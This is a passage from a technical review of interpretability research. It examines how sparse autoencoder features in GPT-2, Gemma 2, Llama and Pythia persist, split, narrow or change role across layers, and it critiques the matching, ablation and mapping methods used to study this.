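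One feature that does last across layers responds to panic. It has a close counterpart in every layer from 0 to 5, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the features in consecutive layers. The labels, written by GPT-3.5, vary much more. The label is the word "panic" in layer 2, a sense of urgency or crisis in layer 4, and the concept of panic in layer 5. The activations hardly changed, but someone reading only the labels would wrongly think that the concept had widened and then narrowed. Balcells and colleagues also found labels that were wrong, such as "padding or cushioning" for a feature that responds to the words "pad" and "pads".

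### Features built from earlier features

Some features look like simple logical combinations of features in the previous layer. Balcells and colleagues searched for these by looking for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours at a necessity or sufficiency of at least 0.999. A feature found by necessity resembles an AND of its two neighbours. For example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are both active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A feature found by sufficiency resembles an OR. For example, a layer 1 feature for the term "Life" is almost always active when either of two layer 0 features is, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms like MetLife Stadium and Half-Life.

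An AND feature is active only on tokens where both of its parents are active, so it is no broader than either. An OR feature is active wherever either parent is, so it is at least as broad as each. The model apparently narrows some concepts and broadens others between the same pair of layers. Balcells and colleagues give examples but no counts, so we can't tell which is more common or whether the balance shifts with depth. The AND and OR labels are also only approximate. High necessity shows that the Estonia feature needs both parents, but a true AND would also be active whenever both parents are, and necessity doesn't test that.

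They also found features that specialise over several layers. A layer 2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economic explanations and scientific data, while a related layer 4 feature responds only to evidence in court. A layer 5 feature for "special" in several contexts is linked to a layer 7 feature for "Special" in the title of a law-enforcement official. These cases contradict the idea that features simply broaden with depth. But they came from clustering linked features and inspecting the groups, which shows that specialisation happens without measuring how often. Feature splitting could produce the same pattern even if the model represents "evidence" the same way in both layers, because the layer 4 SAE could divide it into several units while the layer 2 SAE keeps it whole.

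Features that disappear raise a similar doubt, since the next layer's SAE may just fail to represent them. Balcells and colleagues projected the next layer's SAE error, the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, onto the missing feature's direction. They saw no evidence of the missing features in the error, and suggest that those features may have split or merged with others. But the error would also lack the old direction if the next SAE rebuilt it from several other units. The check therefore rules out one kind of SAE failure but doesn't show whether the model stopped using the old direction.

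These links are correlations. When Balcells and colleagues ablated upstream features, the downstream effect was larger on average for more similar pairs, but they consider the similarity measures only weak indicators of cause. They ablated one feature at a time, which misses cases where either of two upstream features would be enough to activate the downstream one.

### Matching by direction

Matching features by their activity statistics requires a lot of text. The alternative uses only the weights of the SAEs. Layers only add to the residual stream, so information that a layer doesn't alter keeps its direction. If the concept of marriage has some direction after layer 10 and layer 11 doesn't change it, the SAE for layer 11 should learn a feature that writes in nearly the same direction.

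Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (*Mechanistic Permutability*, 2024) applied this idea to Gemma 2 2B, using Google's published SAEs of about 16,000 features per layer. They paired each feature with exactly one feature in another layer by minimising the total squared distance between the SAEs' weights. A language model then compared the labels of matched pairs. Similarity declined gradually as the layers got further apart but remained significant for about five layers.

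Almost no matched pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SAEs, which average 141 active features per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar averages, the matching explained more of the variance. These differences probably aren't the whole explanation, because the matches were still poor from layer 5 to layer 9, where the averages stay between 68 and 73. They also suggest that early features may be more polysemantic and so harder to label, which would be the reverse of the trend in Mahran and Simbeck's small model.

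Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and matched each feature to the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, so several features can share one ancestor. The choice of rule may matter little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs trained on similar activations and finds that the two rules give nearly identical sets of matched features (an overlap of 0.978). The choice could matter more between layers, where features split and merge.

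Laptev and colleagues also looked for the source of each feature. A feature in the residual stream after layer 12 could come from the residual stream after layer 11, from the MLP in layer 12, or from attention in layer 12. For each of these places, they trained or obtained an SAE and took the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction and any direction in that SAE. The scores are s(R) for the earlier residual stream, s(M) for the MLP and s(A) for attention.

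| s(R) | s(M) or s(A) | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Both low | Persisting: the feature came through from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Transformed: the MLP or attention changed an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | New: the MLP or attention created it |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by this method |

The cutoffs between high and low cosine similarity differ by layer. To check the scheme against the model's behaviour, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets, picked five tokens from each sample, and recorded which matched ancestors were active alongside each active feature. Cosine similarities differed between groups with different active ancestors. However, the largest group had no active ancestor, which the researchers attributed to sporadic activations or matching errors. After layer 18, the share of features with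 only an MLP ancestor falls and the share with only a residual-stream ancestor rises, so fewer new features seem to form in Gemma's late layers.

Researchers tested whether an ancestor feature causes its descendant by removing the ancestor's direction from the activations and checking whether the descendant switched off. Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. When a feature had several active ancestors, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Some features stayed active even then, so the method misses some causes.

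### Why two measures of persistence disagree

Balcells and colleagues found the most turnover in GPT-2's late layers, whereas Laptev and colleagues found the least in Gemma's late layers. The models differ, but the definition of a match probably matters too. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied GPT-2 small with the same set of SAEs as Balcells and colleagues, but they matched features by direction and required a cosine similarity of only 0.3. Between layers 0 and 1, 86.8% of features had no match. This fell to 16.0% between layers 1 and 2, and 60–70% of features persisted at each later step. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8% of features had no match across the first step, 51.9% across the second, and under 5% across later ones.

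A cosine of 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees, is a very lenient test, while a correlation of 0.95 is a strict one. The two measures can also disagree about whether a feature persists. A feature could keep its direction while the set of tokens that activate it grows or shrinks. It would then persist by direction but not by activity, even though this is exactly how a concept that broadens or narrows in place would look. A feature could also respond to the same tokens after a layer has moved it to a new direction. The panic feature may be an example, since it passes from layer 0 to layer 1 with a correlation of 0.97, at the step where most directions have no match.

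Cho and colleagues also found that features for a single word persist more strongly across layers than other features (a standardised persistence score of 10.7 against 4.0). They call the other features polysemantic, but this group includes every feature that fails their single-word test, even broad, coherent ones. The stronger persistence of narrow features is some evidence that persistence and broadening are different processes.

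### The particle-physics graph

By matching each layer to the one before it and joining the matches, Laptev and colleagues draw what they call a flow graph, a feature's line of ancestors. One graph starts from a layer 24 feature for particle physics and goes back to the first layer. Here are some of the residual-stream features along it, with shortened labels:

| Layer | Label | s(R) | s(M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
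| 0 | neglect or care in families | | |
| 3 | study results and causes | | |
| 4 | particle physics | | |
| 6 | dark matter detection | | |
| 7 | particle-physics measurements | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 11 | W and Z bosons | | |
| 16 | metrics in particle-physics experiments | | |
| 17 | gauge bosons and their interactions | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | particle physics and the Standard Model | | |
| 24 | Standard Model parameters | | |

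Laptev and colleagues highlight the scores at layers 7 and 17. At layer 7, the closest MLP feature is about datasets and classification, and they propose that this feature shifted the line of features from experiments in general to measurements in particle physics. At layer 17, an MLP feature about gauge theories shifts the line from measurement towards theory. They classify the residual-stream features at both layers as transformed, which means the MLP added new meaning to an existing feature.

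Going by the table of cases, though, an s(R) of 0.30 with an s(M) of 0.82 looks more like a new feature than a transformed one. In their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut a graph wherever s(R) drops below 0.5. Under that rule, the line back from layer 24 stops at layer 17. Layers 7 to 16 form a separate stretch, in which the link to the previous layer is strong and the subject stays close to particle physics. The family feature at layer 0 illustrates that every feature has a nearest neighbour, even when the match is poor.

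Long chains also lose information even when every link is good. If consecutive directions have a cosine of 0.8 and the changes are unrelated, the cosine between the first direction and the last is about 0.33 after five steps. So a graph from layer 0 to layer 24 is better evidence about where a particular layer's feature came from, and shouldn't be read as the history of one concept.

A layer 12 feature for weddings has ancestors concerned with official openings, inaugurations and agreements, so the concept narrows across layers from official events to one kind of ceremony. A layer 12 feature for London has ancestors concerned with fashion. Other researchers had already found that steering strongly with this feature produced text about fashion and exhibitions, which its label does not suggest. The graph may explain that result, but Laptev and colleagues knew of it before they drew the graph.

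### One autoencoder for every layer

The matching problem goes away if every layer shares one dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE on residual-stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Unit 500, for example, is therefore the same unit at every layer. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, and allowed 32 active units for each token at each layer.

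Over 10 million tokens, most units were active at several layers. But on any single prompt, most were active at only one layer, and a unit's layer could differ from one token to another. Units had been expected to switch on at some layer for a given token and stay on through later layers, because the residual stream preserves information.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treat a unit's activation as a distribution over layers, in which each layer's weight is its share of the unit's total activation. The variance of the distribution is zero if the unit is active at only one layer. Suppose a unit is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, equally strongly. The variance for each token is 0. When we pool the tokens, half the activation is at each layer and the variance is 9. Now suppose the unit is equally active at layers 2 and 8 on both tokens. The pooled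 variance is still 9, but so is the variance for each token. Lawson and colleagues use two ratios to separate these cases:

average variance of one unit, pooled over tokens / variance over all units and tokens

average variance of one unit on one token / average variance of one unit, pooled over tokens

The first ratio was between 54 and 88%, so a typical unit's activity is spread over much of the model's depth. The second was roughly 1 to 10%, so the unit's activity on a single token is highly concentrated. The real models are therefore much closer to the case where the unit moves between layers 2 and 8.

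The first ratio broadly increases with model size. Larger models also have more similar residual-stream vectors in adjacent layers, which makes it easier for one unit to be active at several layers. To test whether a unit's activity on a single token is concentrated in few layers because directions change meaning between layers, Lawson and colleagues applied a learned transformation that brought each layer's vectors closer to the final layer's format. Activity on single tokens then spread somewhat more across layers, but the pooled ratio fell to about 37–41%, and the overall pattern remained.

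The limit of 32 active units could exaggerate how briefly units are active. If the marriage direction is the 30th strongest at layer 5 and the 35th at layer 6, it disappears from the SAE's output even though its strength barely changed. Still, the result is a problem for any claim that a concept is located at a certain depth. A concept can reach the same internal form at layer 4 in one sentence and at layer 9 in another, perhaps because the second sentence needs more context to interpret. An average over a layer therefore mixes concepts that the model has finished computing with ones it hasn't.

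Later designs use one set of features to reconstruct several layers together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the crosscoder, in which each feature has one activation but a separate writing direction for each layer. A feature can therefore persist while its direction changes, which cosine matching misses. Some crosscoder features may still belong mostly to one layer, and *fmxcoders* (2026) measures this by comparing the lengths of a feature's writing directions. The score ranges from 1, when all the weight is in one layer, to the number of layers, when the weight is spread equally. Cross-layer transcoders use a related design to model the MLPs, with features from earlier layers contributing directly to later MLP outputs. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), they can separate new features from those carried forward but take a lot of compute to train.

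### Meanings that return

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied 36 layers of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model using about 26,000 exam questions. They trained SAEs on selected layers and applied each one to activations from the other layers. The SAEs for layers 0 and 2 responded strongly near the input and weakly in the middle, and their response partly recovered near the output. The SAEs for layers 10 and 15 responded mostly near their own layers, while the one for layer 30 remained active across the later layers.

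If this is right, a feature can vanish for twenty layers and come back. A method that matches only adjacent layers would record its return as a new feature. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that early and late layers may both represent details of specific tokens, which would make sense for late layers because they have to predict the next token.

The evidence is weak, though. Their SAE had 512 units for vectors of 5,120 numbers and kept only one unit active per input, so it assigns every vector to some unit, even a vector from a layer quite unlike the one it was trained on. Only 211 of the units were active in training. Sawmya and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the most reliable labels for broad school subjects. The team also recorded only the final token of each question. The reappearance might therefore reflect a general similarity between the first and last layers rather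 than the return of a particular concept.

They also followed features over training and across model sizes. Fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts in an SAE trained on the finished model were active in the first thousand training steps, and more than 99% were active at the end. Across ten model sizes, the share of active concepts jumped from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million. These curves show when activations start to resemble those of the finished large model, which may not be when the smaller or younger model acquires the concept.

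### Why a layer's average can rise while its features narrow

A feature may pass through a layer almost unchanged, combine with another, become more specific, disappear, or possibly reappear later. None of these outcomes is clearly common enough to support the idea that features simply broaden with depth. The average breadth of features can still rise, because the features in a late layer are largely different from those in an early layer.

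Suppose a layer has ten features. Four respond to three concepts each and six respond to one, so the average is 1.8 concepts per feature. In the next layer, the four broad features narrow to two concepts each. Of the six one-concept features, two persist unchanged and four disappear. Four new features replace them, each responding to three concepts. The average is now 2.2, although no surviving feature broadened and four of the six narrowed.

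The change in the average has two parts. If s is the share of features that survive,

change in average = s × (average change among survivors) + (1 − s) × (average of new features − average of lost features)

In the example, the surviving features contribute 0.6 × (−0.67) = −0.4, and turnover contributes 0.4 × (3 − 1) = +0.8. If 80% of features turn over at each late layer, as in GPT-2 by the strict measure, turnover has four times the weight of the surviving features. Changes among the surviving features would matter far more in Gemma, where almost all late features have a match by direction.

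The gap between first and second concepts that Mahran and Simbeck saw fall with depth could be falling because individual features mix more concepts, or because late layers add broad features alongside the surviving ones. They could test this by matching features across their eight layers and recomputing the gap for the matched ones only. If the gap still narrowed, individual features would be mixing more concepts with depth. The matching studies described here don't settle this, because they track features without measuring how many concepts each one responds to.

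## Gemma 2: what features read and write at each depth

Most of the studies so far describe a feature by the texts that activate it. An active feature also changes what the model computes next, and it may look broad from those texts but narrow from its effects, or the reverse. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used only the weights to examine both what activates features and what effects they have. They covered Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), using SAEs published by others.

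### Two projections

A language model has two tables of vectors for its tokens. The input embedding turns each token into the vector that enters the first layer. The unembedding, in the output head, gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Liu and Deng compare a feature's reading direction with the first table and its writing direction with the second:

input score of token t = reading direction · input embedding of t

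output score of token t = normalised writing direction · unembedding vector of t

The tokens with the highest input scores should be the ones that activate the feature, and those with the highest output scores are the ones it makes more likely to come next.

Neither score accounts for the layers between the feature and the model's input or output. In an early layer, the residual stream at a token still consists largely of that token's embedding, so the input score is informative, but the output score is less so because many later layers can still alter the effect of what the feature writes. In a late layer, the output score is the more informative one. Both scores are poor guides in the middle of the model, so they are likely to decline somewhat there even if middle features are as meaningful as the rest.

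### Three criteria for a semantic feature

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group. They use three criteria:

- Spelling similarity is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one token into another, divided by the length of the longer token. They average it over all pairs of the ten highest-scoring tokens.
- Embedding similarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of the same ten tokens.
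- Entropy measures how evenly the feature's effect spreads over its 100 highest-scoring tokens. It is near 0 if one token dominates and about 4.605 if all 100 are equal.

The scores have no natural cutoff. Liu and Deng inspected several layers by hand and set each output-side cutoff at the median score of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 16 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B. They chose this depth because features that predict tokens are well formed there but not yet as specialised as in the last layers. They then applied the same cutoffs to every other layer. One feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and similar words, and passes easily:

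| Criterion | Cutoff, Gemma-2-2B | Cutoff, Gemma-2-9B | Freezer feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling similarity (at least) | 0.157 | 0.195 | 0.315 |
| Embedding similarity (at least) | 0.292 | 0.332 | 0.424 |
| Entropy (at most) | 0.612 | 0.550 | 0.084 |

On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features per layer pass all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B, and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. With cutoffs at the median, half of the features in the calibration layer pass each criterion by construction, so the share passing all three in that layer would be 12.5% if the criteria were unrelated and 50% if they were identical. When Liu and Deng loosened the cutoffs to the 25th percentile, the average for Gemma-2-9B rose to 50.5%, and when they tightened them to the 75th, it fell to 10.0%. The ranking of layers hardly changed, and its correlation with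 the original ranking on the output side stayed at or above 0.95. The trend with depth is therefore much more reliable than the percentages.

The spelling criterion favours features that promote variants of one word. The words "wedding", "marriage" and "husband" have an average spelling similarity of 0.17, which would pass in Gemma-2-2B and fail in Gemma-2-9B. A broad but coherent feature for marriage could therefore count as non-semantic, so failing the test doesn't mean that a feature is polysemantic.

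Liu and Deng checked their classification with another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They showed it each feature's five highest-scoring tokens and asked whether these shared one meaning, without revealing how the feature had scored. They used 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing features from each of eight layers, for every model and projection. Its answers matched the classification about 92% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the failing features in this sample fail all three criteria, so the check left out features that pass only one or two, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

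### Pass rates by layer

In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. This U-shape appears on both the input side and the output side. Llama is different:

| Model | Side | Mean pass rate | Trend with depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | input | 24.7% | U-shape |
| Gemma-2-2B | output | 24.0% | U-shape |
| Gemma-2-9B | input | 25.2% | U-shape |
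| Gemma-2-9B | output | 25.6% | U-shape |
| Llama-3.1-8B | input | 8.9% | very high at first, negligible after the first third |
| Llama-3.1-8B | output | 20.8% | near zero at first, over 50% in the last layer |

The models probably differ because Gemma uses one table as both input embedding and unembedding, while Llama has two separate tables. The reading and writing directions of a feature are also similar in Gemma's SAEs, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in the 9B model (about 0.55 in early layers). The two projections therefore measure almost the same thing in Gemma. An early Gemma feature that detects "dog" will probably write in a direction close to the vector for "dog", and so appear to predict "dog" as the next word, even though text rarely repeats a word immediately.

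In Llama, early features detect input tokens, late features predict output tokens, and around layer 11 fewer than 1% of features pass either test. It is reasonable to interpret the two arms of Gemma's U the same way, but the Gemma results alone can't show this.

The input-side results are also less secure. Liu and Deng's input entropy cutoffs for the two Gemma models are 4.6048 and 4.6050, almost exactly the maximum of 4.6052. The cutoffs still separate the lower half of the calibration layer from the upper half, but a feature can pass with its input scores spread almost evenly over 100 tokens.

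### Middle features and attention

A middle feature may matter because of its effect on attention. An attention head computes a query and a key at each token, and the better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the head draws from that earlier token. Liu and Deng projected each feature's writing direction onto the query and key weights of the next layer. In Gemma, the total match between queries and keys is negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, roughly the inverse of the U-shape.

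They also identified specialist features, which would send at least 95% of a head's attention to only ten other features. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features are specialists in at least one head, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama. These figures come from a simulation in which every feature in the SAE competes for attention, whereas only a small fraction are active on a real input. Still, in real text, removing a specialist changed the head's attention far more than removing a non-specialist of similar size, with a median ratio of at least 43 in every layer tested.

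A middle-layer feature that matches no group of tokens may still have a specific function. In Gemma 2, non-semantic features participate more in attention, on average, than semantic ones, although the two groups overlap considerably. Someone who labels features only by words could mistake a feature that directs attention for a vague or mixed one.

### One feature read both ways

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, labels feature 2521 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B "the word et". Its writing direction is closest to the vector for the token "al", and Cho and colleagues found that removing the feature lowers the logit of "al" by 0.38 on average. The feature presumably completes the citation abbreviation "et al." A different SAE trained on the same layer has a feature that Neuronpedia labels as that abbreviation, and removing it lowers the logit of "al" by 2.72. If no other logit changed,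 the odds of "al" would fall by about a third after removing the "et" feature and by about 93% after removing the "et al." feature.

The feature's input reading, "et", could suggest French or Latin text, and its output reading, "al", means little alone. Both readings are narrow, and together they identify the feature's role, which is to complete "et al."

Breadth can also differ between the two readings. Suppose a late feature in the model trained on novels raises the probability of the word "fortune". It will be active wherever that word is likely to come next, including in sentences about marriages, inheritances and gambling debts. It might respond almost equally to Mahran and Simbeck's prompts about marriage and wealth, which gives a small gap, even though its direct effect is to promote a single word. If late layers contain more such features, the average gap will shrink with depth even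 if the model isn't mixing the concepts of marriage and wealth.

In early layers, a feature can have narrow inputs but broad effects. A feature that is active only on "bishop" responds to a single word, but later layers can use that word's presence to predict chess moves, church titles or surnames. Whether early features seem narrow and late ones broad therefore depends partly on whether the researcher describes their inputs or their effects.

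### Removing features at different depths

An output score is a prediction from weights, so Liu and Deng tested it by removing features while the models processed real text. For each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama, they took up to 100 features that pass on the output side and ran the model on the text that activates each one most strongly. Removing the feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature of similar size on the same text changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

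Cho and colleagues ran a larger experiment on features that stand for a single word. They selected features whose writing direction is much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and measured the change in that token's logit. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers. The result held at all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B but at only 9 of the 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B, a smaller and newer model, with Google's SAEs.

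They conclude that these features become more necessary to the output with depth, which is true of Gemma but not of Llama. The table shows the size of the logit change in both experiments at some of the layers that both tested. The first column of results is Liu and Deng's, and the second is Cho and colleagues'.

| Model and layer | Features chosen by output score | Features chosen by match to input embedding |
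| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.414 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.108 |

The sizes aren't comparable between columns because Liu and Deng used each feature's strongest text and reported medians, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all active positions. But the trends in Llama clearly differ. The effect grows towards the output for features chosen by output score, whereas for features chosen by input embedding it peaks at 1.83 in layer 1 and then shrinks. This is most likely because Llama's input and output tables differ, so writing towards a token's input embedding doesn't directly promote that token.

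Gemma uses the same vector for a token's embedding and its output, so removing a feature that writes towards that vector near the last layer will almost automatically lower the token's logit. To test whether this explains the result, Cho and colleagues compared their features with others whose writing directions were also close to the token's embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of nine tests. Good matches were scarce, however, with a median difference in cosine of 0.18 for Gemma and 0.51 for Llama. At layer 1 of Llama, removing even these imperfect controls lowered the logit by 1.32, compared with 1.91 for the single-word features, so writing direction alone may explain much of the effect there.

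The experiment also suits late features better than early ones. If an early feature detects "dog", the experiment measures whether removing it makes the model less likely to predict "dog" immediately after "dog", which is a poor test of a word detector. Cho and colleagues partly address this by measuring disturbance in later layers. Removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance as removing late ones. But a feature in the first quarter of a 26-layer model has roughly seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total is a sum over layers, this could explain much of the difference.

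The choice of SAE also matters. On layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width that allow different numbers of active features per token. The average logit drop was 0.152 with 25 active features and 0.036 with 100, a fourfold difference in apparent importance that comes from a training setting.

They also describe Llama's features as redundant because, after removal, the target token's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 98% of them, compared with 62–71% for Google's SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. Yet the median drop in the final logit was 0.374 in Llama and 0.0024 in Gemma-2-2B, so by that measure Llama's features are far more important. A claim that a feature is necessary therefore has to specify the SAE, the quantity measured and the layer where it is read.

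### Concepts and operations

Some features may represent operations rather than concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds in three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. For concepts, they selected features that help change the country the model associates with a city without changing other facts about the city. For operations, they used tasks such as copying a word from earlier in a random sequence or applying an invented rule ("Every storpist is a stopin"). They kept features active on at least 90% of a task's examples, which left 4 to 78 features per task.

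In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words among distractors and give the label that the prompt had assigned to the pair. Removing one such set, nine features from a single SAE, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples that the model had answered correctly. Removing nine random features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6%.

Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Removing a feature that always promotes "France" should change the logits in nearly the same direction every time. Of the 239 features selected for operations, only three behaved this way. For 159, the method could not assign a shape to the effects, and for 74 the effects were diffuse. Inconsistent effects make sense for copying, since a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words.

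Concept features were only somewhat more orderly. Depending on the SAE, 14–36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions. Only 25 of about 10,600 had effects in a single consistent direction. For example, a feature that represents a country can affect different words in different sentences.

The two sets of features don't overlap in any of the SAEs, so the study doesn't show a single feature carrying both a concept and an operation. It also selects the two sets by different methods. Because it covers only one layer, it provides no evidence about depth. Liu and Deng provide better evidence that one feature can have both roles. A feature writes a single vector, and every later component reads that vector through its own weights, so the same vector can promote a word and redirect attention. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise tokens can play a larger part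 in attention than other features. A feature labelled "the word bishop" might therefore also help the next layer find related words elsewhere in the sentence.

### What automatic labels leave out

Most automatic labels describe the input side of a feature, because a language model writes them by summarising what the feature's most activating texts have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares these labels with labels based on a feature's effect on the output, in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what activates a feature, and labels from outputs were better at predicting its effects, often by as much as 15–30%. Combining the two kinds improved both predictions.

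The mismatch between what a feature reads and what it writes affects steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a Gemma 2 feature that is strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it to high strength makes the model repeat "school" rather than write about primary things.

*From Input to Output* (2026) covers 215 features for which both an input description and an output description passed the study's checks. The input description often missed what the feature promotes. One feature is active on text about programme eligibility and promotes "apply" and "file". Another, at layer 12, is active on currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Its input description covers currency and exchange rates but not nationality, so an auditor searching the input descriptions for links between nationality and money would miss it. If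 she found it, she would still have to work out whether it reflects a prejudice or just phrases like "Iraqi dinar".

The 215 features came from a pool of 250, a much higher share than the quarter that pass Liu and Deng's output test. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the pool may not be typical and *From Input to Output* measures effects by intervening on the model, which captures changes that pass through later layers. This should increase measured effects most for middle features, whose effects are mostly indirect.

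*SAEExplainer* (2026) scores a label on how well it describes both the text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input score, a language model writes examples based on the label, and the researchers check whether they activate the feature. For the output score, the researchers generate one set of texts while amplifying the feature and two more while amplifying random features, and a language model tries to pick the set that matches the label. A label such as "the word et" could do well on the first test and fail the second, in which case an auditor could not infer the feature's effects from its label.

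## Maps of concept clusters from the first layers to the last

Whether concepts become more entangled depends on where the features for different concepts lie relative to one another, so following single features through the layers can't show it. One approach maps each layer by treating the direction of each SAE feature as a point, so that features with strongly overlapping directions lie close together.

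### Drawing the map

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for mapping SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs have about 65,000 features at each of the model's 26 layers, too many to inspect, so the maps show only features that match a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. The other, compiled with help from a language model, has 1,683 academic topics from eight disciplines. A feature matches "honey" if its machine-written label on Neuronpedia is close enough in meaning to the word "honey", as measured by a text-embedding model.

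The tool draws each layer in two ways. One is UMAP, a common method for flattening high-dimensional data, which finds each point's nearest neighbours and arranges the points on a plane so that neighbours are close together and other points are farther apart. Some distortion is unavoidable because a plane has room for only three equally distant points. Six mutually perpendicular directions are all equally far apart, for example, so UMAP has to place some of them closer together than others. It also rescales distances around each point to suit the local crowding, so a tight clump and a loose one can look equally dense. The gaps between clusters are also a poor guide to the real distances.

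Ball mapper, the other method, doesn't flatten anything. It picks a feature, draws a ball of fixed radius around it in the full space, moves on to a feature that no ball covers yet, and repeats until every feature is inside some ball. Each ball becomes a node in a network, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Suppose the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is 0.4 between features for sugar and honey, 0.45 between honey and bee, 0.4 between bee and wasp, and at least 0.7 between every other pair. The result depends on the radius and sometimes on the starting point:

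| Radius | Starting feature | Nodes | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | sugar | sugar–honey; honey–bee–wasp | through honey |
| 0.50 | honey | sugar–honey–bee; bee–wasp | through bee |
| 0.42 | any | sugar–honey; bee–wasp | none |

In the second row, sugar and bee share a node because both are near honey, although they are 0.7 apart. A shared node therefore doesn't show that two features overlap. The tool estimates the radius from the distances in the data and, by default, shrinks it until no node has more than five features, so two layers may appear at different scales.

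### One cluster, then two, then one

In the UMAP maps, the everyday things form one dense mass in the early layers, gradually separate into two large clusters in the middle layers, and recombine in the deep layers. Ball mapper shows several smaller clusters in the middle layers that don't appear in the UMAP maps. The academic subjects stay fairly clustered throughout and change much less between layers.

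Yan and colleagues suggest that the model starts with broad representations, refines them into specialised concepts and then integrates them into high-level abstractions. Broad early representations fit badly with the evidence that early features often respond to a single word. Many narrow features can also sit close together on the map, so a dense mass there doesn't show that the features are broad. The researchers don't report what distinguishes the two middle clusters, so it is hard to say which concepts the model separates there.

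At layer 23, one node on the boundary between food and animals contains features for sugar, honey and bee. The link makes sense, since bees make honey and people eat it. But the node is weak evidence about how associations change with depth, because Yan and colleagues show it only at that layer. They compare food with electronic devices at both ends of the model, and the result does not fit the recombination pattern. Features for the two categories are mixed and scattered in the early layers but form clearer groups, further apart, in the deeper ones. So two categories can separate steadily while the map as a whole splits and merges again.

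Some local relationships hardly change across layers. A search for "fox" returns features about Fox News at layer after layer, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbour. Here the selection matched the word rather than the animal, which is a weakness of the method. It also leaves out features with vague or wrong labels. That could matter most in late layers, where a label based on activating texts may miss what a feature does to the output.

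All of these patterns were identified by eye, without a score for how separated two clusters are or a comparison with randomly chosen features. UMAP also distorts how close some features are, including two music album features that are nearest neighbours in the full space and share a ball mapper node with a third. I would treat the split in the middle layers as a hypothesis to test quantitatively.

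### The shape of the whole cloud

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, supply some numbers, also for Gemma-2-2B. They treat all of a layer's features as one cloud of points and ask how far its shape departs from a round one. A cloud has a set of perpendicular axes, ordered from the widest to the narrowest, and the eigenvalue of each axis is the cloud's variance along it. In a round cloud the eigenvalues are nearly equal. Li and colleagues found that they fall off roughly as a power law:

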